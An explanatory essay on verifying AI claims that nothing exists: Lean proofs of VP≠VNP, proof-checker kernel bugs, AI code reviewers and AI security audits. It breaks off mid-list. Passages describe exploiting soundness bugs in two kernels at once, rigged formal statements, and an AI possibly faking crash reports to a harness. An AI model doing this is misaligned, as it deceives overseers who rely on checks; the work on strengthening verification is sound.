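The November result is about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with almost the same formula. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Written out in full, each formula has n! products for an n × n matrix, or about 3.6 million for n = 10.

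An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and it can reuse intermediate results. The determinant has circuits whose size grows only as a fixed power of n. VP is the class of families of polynomials whose circuit size, degree and number of variables all grow no faster than a fixed power of n. VNP is a class that appears larger, in which each polynomial is a sum of exponentially many values of a VP polynomial. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so the two classes are equal exactly when the permanent has small circuits too. This holds for ordinary numbers but not in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because there the permanent equals the determinant.

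Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP and VNP differ. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model, and OpenAI published its own less than four hours later. Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that, according to Anthropic's theorem, circuits for the permanent need a size of at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), or equivalently n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), for some constant c > 0. The exponent in the second form grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The theorem does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than algebraic circuits.

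Someone who doubts the Jacobian result can check it by substituting the three points. A proof of VP ≠ VNP can't be checked that way, because it has to cover every small circuit at once. Trying a billion circuits and finding that none computes the permanent would leave all the others untested. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its version for the proof assistant Lean has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

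Mathematicians sometimes treat a failed search as evidence that nothing better exists. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, recalls a half-serious plan to start believing that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for 35 days. But in November OpenAI proved that every arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch had never considered that someone might prove such a bound.

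### A counterexample that needs an impossibility proof

Some counterexamples are harder to check than the Jacobian one. One to the invariant subspace problem, a question about Hilbert space, would be harder. Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. One can think of its points as infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A bounded linear operator moves these points, preserves addition and scaling, and never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor.

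A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator moves none of its points outside it. When a globe turns, for example, its axis is an invariant line and the plane of its equator is an invariant plane. The question is whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace besides the origin alone and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains every point its own points approach.)

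A counterexample is a single operator without such a subspace. Nobody can test it by putting in numbers, although it looks like a witness. One has to show that, for each of infinitely many subspaces, the operator moves some point of the subspace outside it. Equivalently, if we start from any nonzero point and apply the operator repeatedly, combinations of the resulting points must come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Otherwise, the points they do approach would form such a subspace. So whoever receives the operator still needs a proof of a negative claim about it.

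OpenAI's counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, published in December 2026, depends on a proof of impossibility. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Confirming the difference requires proving that no smooth and smoothly reversible map turns one space into the other. OpenAI published a Lean proof along with its papers, and Lean accepted the central theorem.

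The proof of VP ≠ VNP and the lower bound for matrix multiplication suggest that AI can succeed even where answers are not easy to check, since neither contains an example that a reader could test.

### How Lean checks a claim about every number

Fortnow presented VP ≠ VNP as proved a day after its release, when no mathematician had yet worked through all 70 pages. To see what Lean's approval contributes, take a much smaller negative claim, that n + 1 = n has no solution among the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, the claim and its proof take three lines:

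```
theorem no_solution : ∀ n : Nat, n + 1 ≠ n
  | 0     => Nat.succ_ne_zero 0
  | m + 1 => fun h => no_solution m (Nat.succ.inj h)
```

The first line is the formal statement that for every natural number n, n + 1 differs from n. Its meaning depends on definitions. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, and defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). By these rules, n + 1 is the successor of n.

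The other two lines are a proof by induction. The second line proves the case n = 0, using the fact that zero is not the successor of anything. The third proves the case m + 1 from the case m. In that line, h stands for a supposed proof that (m + 1) + 1 = m + 1. Numbers with equal successors are equal, so h would give m + 1 = m, which the case m rules out.

Lean turns these lines into a proof term, which works like a program that takes any supposed solution and returns a contradiction. Given a supposed solution n = 3, it would derive one for 2, then for 1, then for 0, where none is possible. Lean's kernel checks that each part of the term has the form that the next part needs, and that the argument for m + 1 relies only on the case of m. It doesn't run the program on any number. The term is finite, so the check ends even though the claim covers infinitely many numbers. Longer proofs usually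 rely on tactics, which are small programs that search for steps and assemble the term. A bug in a tactic is mostly harmless because the kernel still checks the finished term.

A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it cites. Three axioms are standard. If the list includes "sorryAx", the author has written "sorry" somewhere in place of a proof, leaving a gap. Any other axiom on the list is an assumption that someone added. Rute (2025) advised people who bring AI proofs of open problems to the Lean community that every extra axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

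### A correct proof of the wrong statement

None of these checks can establish that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is at least 3. The lines look right, and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

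That slip would be noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Rute mentions proofs with contradictory conditions placed before the theorem. For example, anything follows from the assumption that some natural number is less than 0, so Lean would correctly accept the proof. Impossibility theorems are also vulnerable to definitions that are too narrow. If the Lean definition of an algebraic circuit didn't allow the reuse of intermediate results, the theorem about the permanent would rule out only a weaker kind of circuit. That theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept a valid proof of it. By contrast, a definition that is too narrow usually makes it harder to prove that something exists.

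Reading the statement is normally much faster than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed for that statement take about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. In Xena's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That argument is fair for a complete list of groups, where a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false, but much weaker for a lower bound on circuits, where a mistake may make the theorem true for the wrong reason.

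### The 722 manuscripts

A release described as "with Lean code" can include many manuscripts that have none. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, about 45% of them with Lean code. Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three for errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Xena confirms that those three, which had a sign error, came without Lean code.

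A proof checker should catch a sign error, so finding one in a manuscript without Lean code fits the view that formal proofs help. But this is weak evidence, because more than half the manuscripts had no Lean code, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway.

Having Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean has checked a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. OpenAI's papers on four-dimensional spheres prove that infinitely many exotic ones exist, while the Lean theorem covers only one, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

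Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked the Xena post's author to look at the result. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

A proof can be accepted some time before people understand it. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of equations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and the proof had a Lean formalisation, but she still spent weeks with colleagues working out the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, quotes her first impression of the paper: "So much unclear and doesn't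 make sense." People who work through a proof like this may also notice if the formal statement is the wrong one.

### Accepting proofs from untrusted authors

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to deceive the reader. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For honest attempts, it is usually enough that Lean reports no errors and that the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected. A program called lean4checker can also replay the stored proof through the kernel, which catches theorems that were added without a kernel check.

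None of this is enough against a determined attacker, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. The author's file might change how Lean interprets the statement or tamper with the user's computer. The manual therefore recommends a tool called Comparator for such cases. The user writes the statement in a separate file, without a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes what happens next:

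1. The tool compiles the author's file in a sandbox, which keeps its code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files.
3. It rejects the proof if it uses an axiom that the user has not permitted.
4. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel called nanoda, which is written in another programming language.

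Comparator thus deals with the problem that Sundance illustrated, in which the prover supplied both the proof and the statement. The user still has to get the statement right, which takes care when the question is open. Suppose the user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for an answer A and a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if A does. The prover can set A to be the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and Comparator accepts it. According to the documentation, a person or another tool should therefore inspect any answer of this kind.

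The kernel itself had serious bugs in 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers (2026) fixed it on 22 July. An attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. A second bug, which did affect Comparator, came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", but it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain definitions of data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour or so of the report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem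 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

nanoda did not have that bug, yet it accepted the disproof as well. It had an unrelated bug of its own, and Kumar had written a proof that exploited both, as Lean's developers (2026) explain in their release notes. A second kernel is good protection against honest mistakes, since two separately written programs are unlikely to go wrong on the same proof by accident. An author who is trying to deceive can look for one bug in each. Adding more kernels makes this harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

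Lean's developers have responded by supporting more kernels and testing them against each other. Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests whether kernels accept valid proofs and reject false ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains a false proof whose file includes a corrupted rule for reasoning about natural numbers. A faulty kernel might compare that rule with itself instead of working out the correct one. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, one experimental kernel, a modified version of nanoda, accepted 100 of the 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 false ones.

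## AI code reviews that approve a change

Most software changes start from a few paragraphs of English describing what someone wants fixed, whereas a theorem in Lean has an exact statement, even if it is sometimes the wrong one. An AI coding agent reads the description and writes a patch, a set of changes to the program's files, and often a second AI reviews the patch before it goes into the main code. If the reviewer reports a bug, a developer can run the program and see whether the bug occurs. A reviewer that approves the patch is making a much broader claim, that the new code does what the description asks on every relevant input and breaks nothing that worked before.

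Approvals often contain nothing to check. In a prompt from *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, the model must list the bugs it finds and "Return [] only if absolutely no bugs exist." A review that reports no bugs is therefore just an empty list.

### Code that is not there

Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a list of changed lines does not show what is missing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django's `isnull` filter selects database records by whether a field is empty, so its argument should be True or False. The task was to make Django reject anything else, and the agent added a check with this condition:

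```
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

Here `self.rhs` is the argument. The check is in the right place, and the agent wrote a test for it. But Python treats 1 and True as equal, so the integer 1 passes as one of the two permitted values. The patch also needed to check the argument's type, and it failed one of the project's official tests, which the agent had not seen.

The example is typical of the 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 that Guo and colleagues collected. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. According to the official tests, 101 of the attempts were defective. Of these, 76 left out something the issue required, nine broke something that had worked, and 16 changed nothing.

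When shown only the changed lines, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, missed all nine omissions in a development set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. In another test, the researchers removed one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches. Given organised notes on the patches, Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Both models caught all 15 when the notes also named the missing piece, so they could recognise an omission but often didn't know what to look for.

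### How much current reviewers miss

Newer models miss less, but still a great deal. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Using stricter tests and a recheck of every patch, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers had the issue and the code, and could run programs and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. These are the shares of wrong patches that they approved:

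| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Most settings rejected two or three of the 35 correct patches, and the worst rejected seven.

How far an approval can be trusted also depends on how many patches are wrong before review. Among Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests, about one in six fails the stricter tests. At that rate, review by Opus at high effort roughly halves the share of wrong patches, from 17% of all patches to 9% of those it approves. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product runs an AI review before every code upload, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

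The miss rates may still be overstated, because the stricter tests sometimes require behaviour that the issue does not. A model that later examined the wrong patches judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only six of the 55 cases, and that it did not in 32. Opus at high effort approved one of the six and 17 of the 32. Some of those 17 approvals may be defensible, but bug reports are seldom precise enough to settle the question.

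The written reviews contain more information than the verdicts. Of the 290 approvals of wrong patches, 111 described the defect that made the patch wrong. A developer could catch these by reading the comments, but a program that acts only on the verdict would miss them. Models also approved the patch whenever they skipped their reasoning step. Opus skipped it 18 times at low effort, and six of those patches were wrong.

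Remembering the official fix did not help Opus catch wrong patches either. It could write out many of these fixes from the issue alone, which suggests it had seen them in training. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it remembered in full, and 31% for issues whose fix it remembered in part. It may have compared the patch with the remembered fix instead of checking it against the issue, but the correlation could have other causes.

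*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, which avoided much of the dispute over what counts as wrong. The reviewers examined 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, using the standard review prompt of the coding tool Copilot CLI. Each change had introduced one of these bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

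Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged, and 64.2% of the bugs found only after merging. The 64.2% figure is more relevant to someone who relies on approvals, because those bugs had already got past human reviewers.

AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases at one company. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for visible bugs. Finding the others requires knowing the rest of the code or running it, but even Opus 5 executed code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. Some reviewers also trusted misleading comments or descriptions that came with the change.

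The standard prompt encourages reviewers to report only important findings. This spares developers trivial comments, but it makes a review with no findings weaker evidence that the code has no bugs. A prompt that pushed the models to explore more widely improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Yang and colleagues could not measure how often reviewers wrongly object to good code, because every change in their benchmark contained a bug.

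### A form for the reviewer to fill in

Instead of accepting a bare verdict, one can require the reviewer to argue for it. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried this on a closely related task. An agent sees two patches for the same issue and has to decide whether they are equivalent, meaning that every test in the project gives the same result with both. If one of the patches is known to be correct, this amounts to reviewing the other. "Equivalent" is the negative answer, since it claims that no test tells the two apart. The agent may read the whole project but not run it, and it has to complete a form with these fields:

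1. **Definitions:** what "equivalent" means and which tests count.
2. **Premises:** what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. **Analysis of the tests:** for each relevant test, whether it passes or fails with each patch, with a trace through the code as the reason.
4. **Edge cases:** unusual inputs that the tests exercise, and what each patch does with them.
5. **Counterexample, or why there is none:** for "not equivalent", a test whose results differ. For "equivalent", a reason why no such test exists.
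6. **Conclusion:** the verdict, derived from the definition.

One pair of patches concerns a Django function that should return the last two digits of a year but went wrong for years before 1000. For the year 476, it should return "76". Patch 1 computes the result like this:

```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Patch 1 uses `format`, seemingly to pad the year to "0476" and take the last two characters. Patch 2 instead divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder, 76. An agent without the form concluded that both patches return "76" and are equivalent.

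An agent given the form had to trace what `format` does, so it looked up the definition. Python searches the current file for a name before checking its built-in functions, and this file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date. When Patch 1 passes it the number 476, the function tries to read the day from that number and crashes. The test for years before 1000 therefore fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2. The agent entered this test as its counterexample, which a developer could confirm by running the test once.

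Ugare and Chandra compared the two methods on 170 pairs that they had chosen to be difficult, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent:

| | Without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Most of the gain came from pairs that were equivalent. The percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If that was the set, the form reduced false claims of a difference from 22 to 7, but false claims of equivalence only from 15 to 12. In a review, a false claim of equivalence can let a bad patch through. Ugare and Chandra say such claims made up roughly half of the 19 remaining errors, and explain that the agent usually failed to trace a relevant path or overlooked part of a test.

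In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 AI-written patches with the correct fix. It was right in 93% of cases with the form and 87% without it. In some of the remaining errors, the agent guessed what a library function did from its name. In others, it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant, much as the Claude reviewers described defects in patches they approved.

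The form that Ugare and Chandra have the agent complete is only part of the prompt, and no program checks what the agent enters. They call the completed form a certificate and write that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but if the agent invents a trace or leaves out the one test that matters, the form looks just as complete. In a separate set of questions about code, for example, the agent carefully traced five functions, missed a check elsewhere in the program and gave a confident wrong answer. The completed form is still useful evidence, because it makes the agent look further and gives a human reviewer specific claims to test. But Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that it can't be checked automatically, as a formal proof can.

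An approval depends on the weakest entry, the one for "equivalent", where the agent only has to give a reason in prose. For "not equivalent", it has to name a test that anyone can run.

### Checking the reasoning, or doing without it

Chandra had earlier worked with Sistla, Balakrishnan and others on a way to check such reasoning by machine. In their paper *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a model translated an agent's explanation into Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. A separate program then tested whether the conclusion followed from the facts.

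In a small example from the paper, a function called `output` should only ever receive zero. The code sets a to 0, d to 2 and c to a copy of a, then passes d and c to `output`. The agent's claims become facts such as "d is not zero" and "c is a copy of a", and a rule declares the program unsafe if `output` receives anything other than zero. From these facts, the checker finds the problem with d. But if the agent had recorded d as zero, the checker would have found nothing wrong. Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the facts support the conclusion, but an explanation is reliable only if the code also supports the facts.

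Even this partial check exposed six of the eight errors the agent made when it judged 20 pairs of programs for equivalence. In a typical mistake, the agent assumed from their names that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` must be opposites. In another 20 cases, the agent had to explain a known bug in which a program used a variable before giving it a value, and the check confirmed its reasoning in 13. These results show that the method can work, but the samples are too small to give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

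A model can also be right without being able to prove it. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models whether C programs from a verification competition stop on every input. Turing proved that no method can answer this question correctly for every possible program, but the competition's collection has only 2,328. When the researchers accepted a verdict only if ten runs agreed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every specialised tool except the competition's winner.

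If a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe such a run as a graph containing a loop, and a verification tool checked the description. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, its description was valid only 41.4% of the time. All its descriptions had the right format, so the tool rejected the invalid ones because of their content.

"This program always stops" is the negative answer, because it claims that no input makes the program run forever. The models did not have to supply evidence for this answer. Under the competition's scoring rules, a correct "always stops" earned two points, while a correct "can run forever" earned one point with valid evidence and none without it. The penalty for a wrong "always stops" was 32 points. This discourages guessing only when someone already knows the right answer, and developers who ask an AI about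 their own program usually don't.

### Code that decides what counts as evidence

A reviewer's form becomes more reliable if the model can't decide for itself that it has filled it in properly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, built a system called AGINT in which the model proposes entries and an ordinary program, the harness, decides whether to admit them. The harness also grades the evidence by fixed rules:

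| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Open | None yet |
| Filled | Prose without a recognised reference to the code |
| Cited | A reference to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | A result that the harness obtained by running code |

If the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the entry counts as "cited" at best, because only a run by the harness earns the top grade. The model can't delete an entry once the harness has admitted it, and anyone can recompute the grades and the verdict from the stored record without running the model again.

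To review a patch, the model analyses a sample of the tests, cites the relevant code and predicts whether each test will pass. The harness refuses an approval if the model predicts even one failure. If the model predicts that all the tests will pass, it must still recheck its least certain prediction, confirm that the tests exist and account for those it did not trace. An approval should require more evidence than a rejection because it is the broader claim.

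He and colleagues compared AGINT with a plain agent and with Ugare and Chandra's form. Half the patches in each benchmark were correct, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%:

| Model and benchmark | Plain agent | Form | AGINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8, DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
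| GLM-5, DeepSWE | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

GLM-5, the weaker model, approved nearly everything when it worked alone or with the form. AGINT made it reject more bad patches on SWE-bench-Live, but its verdicts on DeepSWE were still close to guessing. With Opus 4.8 the differences were small, and the researchers do not claim an effect. They ran the plain agent and the form only once each, so even moderate differences may be due to chance.

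AGINT's rules leave a large gap in these reviews. The harness did not run any code, so no entry could get a grade higher than "cited", which shows only that the cited line exists. The harness can block an approval that contradicts the record, but it can't check whether the model interpreted the cited code correctly.

### The 182 warnings that nobody reproduced

A different experiment used AGINT's highest grade. Two static analysers, which look for likely bugs without running a program, had produced 475 warnings about possible null dereferences in Java projects. A null dereference occurs when a program tries to use an object that isn't there, which makes the program crash. For each warning, GLM-5 wrote small programs meant to trigger the crash. The harness ran them and accepted one only if the crash began at the line in the warning. It confirmed 293 of the 475 warnings. GLM-5 with an ordinary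 command line confirmed 253 by the same standard.

The remaining 182 warnings are undecided. Some may be false alarms, and others may be real bugs whose trigger GLM-5 did not find within its limit of 12 submitted programs and 200 turns. AGINT reports them as "no witness found in budget" and never as false alarms. For this reason, He and colleagues treat 293 as the minimum number of real bugs.

AGINT was also tested on 142 pairs of small test programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. It reproduced the fault in all 142 faulty versions and in none of the repaired ones, although GLM-5 submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired versions. For programs like these, a failed search would be strong evidence that there is no bug. But the 182 warnings come from real projects, where it can be much harder to reach the suspicious line, so the same accuracy can't be assumed for them. A better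 estimate would require testing on known bugs of similar difficulty.

Even a confirmed crash does not show that a real user of the code could trigger the bug. Two of the fake crash reports that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the part of the harness that recognises crashes. No model tried to fake a crash report in the experiments, but an AI that gained from false confirmations might try it.

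### When a passing test justifies approval

Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement groundable if an independent check, such as a test, can settle it. They gave the same reviewers several kinds of evidence and compared the results. When reviewers had organised but unchecked notes on a patch, including lists of work that might be missing, they caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. With such notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the 32 development-set attempts and rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

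The researchers then gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. These are three of the six reviewers on the other 122 attempts:

| Reviewer | Defects caught with notes | Good patches rejected with notes | Defects caught with test results | Good patches rejected with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

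The other three also did better on both measures, so Qwen-2.5-72B was the only model that did not reject fewer good patches. However, the same official tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so a perfect score means that the reviewer read the results properly, not that it could judge the code. In a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected ten because it misread a passing result as a failure. Guo and colleagues recommend that a simple program act on clear test results directly, without passing them through a model.

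In practice, new patches have no official tests, so the system also has a version that works without them. It rejects empty patches and patches that introduce errors a static check can find. For the rest, a model writes a test based on the issue and the patch. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then approves the patch if the patched code passes the test and rejects it otherwise. Llama decides the remaining cases and may abstain.

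This version caught 76% of the defects in 121 attempts but also rejected 66% of the good patches. The automatic steps settled only 36 of the attempts. The other 85 went to Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests were weak evidence, particularly for approving a patch. Patches that failed their generated test were defective 82% of the time, compared with 74% of all patches, and patches that passed were correct 30% of the time, compared with 26% of all patches. One generated test for a Django issue failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, as it should, but it covered only part of what the issue required, and the patch failed the official tests.

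## Security audits that report no vulnerabilities

A security audit covers a whole program or a large part of one, while a patch review covers only a few changed lines and whatever they affect. An auditor that reports no vulnerabilities claims that no attacker can make the program do anything its owners want to prevent. Owners often rely on that claim when they let the program handle money or private data.

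### What AI agents missed in eight audits

Dedaub sells audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums. In November 2026 Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, compared eight of the company's older audit reports with what AI agents found in the same code without seeing the reports. Some agents were just a flagship model with one short prompt. Others were pipelines that mapped the code, searched it in parallel and tried to prove each bug. The table counts a bug as found if at least one agent caught it:

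| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Found by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

An owner who relied on a single agent would miss more bugs. Six of the audits covered contracts written in Solidity, a widely used smart-contract language, and those contracts had 22 of the serious bugs. The median agent found 45% of these, while all the agents together found 73%. The median was only 23% in June, so these figures may soon be out of date.

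The medium-severity bugs that AI still misses tend to be in business logic, accounting and the protocol's specification. These bugs seldom crash a program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. An automated tool can recognise a crash in any program, but it needs the correct figures to recognise an accounting error.

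Dedaub has a commercial interest in showing that AI can't replace its auditors, and it ran each agent only once. But the agents also found 16 serious bugs that were missing from the human auditors' reports, two of high and 14 of medium severity. Mansouri argues against relying on agents alone for audits. A bug bounty rewards finding one serious bug in any project, whereas an auditor has to find as many bugs as possible in one particular project and then say whether it is ready to use.

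For its March 2026 report *AI Is Not Ready for Security Audits*, the nonprofit MAGIC Grants tested AI on code from Serai, a planned cryptocurrency exchange. Human experts had already spent three engineer-weeks examining the Ethereum part of Serai, according to MAGIC Grants' *Serai Ethereum Smart Contract Audited by Trail of Bits* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Serai DEX* (2025) lists only two issues from that review, both informational. Code with so few known bugs is a good test of how many false alarms an AI raises, but a poor test of how much it misses.

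A further search can find a more serious bug than any found before. The audit firm zkSecurity used AI agents with expert-written instructions to examine CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from Cloudflare, and confirmed six bugs. It then ran its own audit tool, zkao, which found a seventh. According to zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Cloudflare rated only the seventh bug critical.

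The seventh bug was in a scheme that encrypts a message so that only people with certain attributes can read it, such as those who work in finance and are in the USA. To enforce the "and", the scheme should split a secret into two shares and tie one to each condition, so that neither share is enough alone. The code gave the whole secret to the first condition and zero to the second. The software also wrapped every policy in an outer "and", and every key met the first condition of that "and", so any key could open any message. A test that only checked whether entitled people could read a message would have passed.

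The agents' severity ratings were also unreliable. They rated one flaw in CIRCL's signature checking as medium, but Cloudflare confirmed it as high. A report of "no high-severity findings" can therefore be wrong even when the agent has found the bug.

### Overflows that six tools missed

Static analysers also leave large gaps. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked language models to write code for security-sensitive tasks and used the SMT solver z3 to look for flaws in the results. A typical flaw is in this line of C, which requests memory for n integers of four bytes each:

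```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round at 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, the product 4n is 2^32 + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program then has room for only one integer but may write more than a billion. z3 can find such a value of n.

Six widely used static analysers missed 88 of the 90 programs in which z3 had found a flaw. They flagged the other two only because the code also called a dangerous text function. A clean result from all six would therefore be almost no evidence that a program is free of overflows of this kind.

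However, the comparison favours the solver. A tool from the company that Blain and Noiseux founded selected the 90 programs, so the comparison started from flaws that this tool can find. Also, z3's proof applies to a formula in which n can be any 32-bit value and the multiplication uses 32 bits. A 64-bit computer normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, where n = 2^30 + 1 causes no overflow. Some of the "proven" flaws may therefore not exist in the compiled programs. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven selected flaws of various kinds and triggered six.

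They also showed 89 of the programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o.

Different methods can give conflicting results for most of the code. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), the verification tool ESBMC flagged 1,160 programs that had passed sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program to catch memory errors while it runs. The sanitizers flagged 537 programs that ESBMC had not. AI-written code even looked safer than human code under ESBMC but less safe under the sanitizers.

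### A proof that travels with the code

A proof that some class of flaw is absent is the strongest evidence an audit can offer. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a way to deliver such a proof to someone who does not trust the program's author. It is called proof-carrying code and works like this:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never reads outside its arrays".
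2. The author sends the program together with a proof.
3. The user's own software works out from the program which logical statement must be true for the program to obey the policy.
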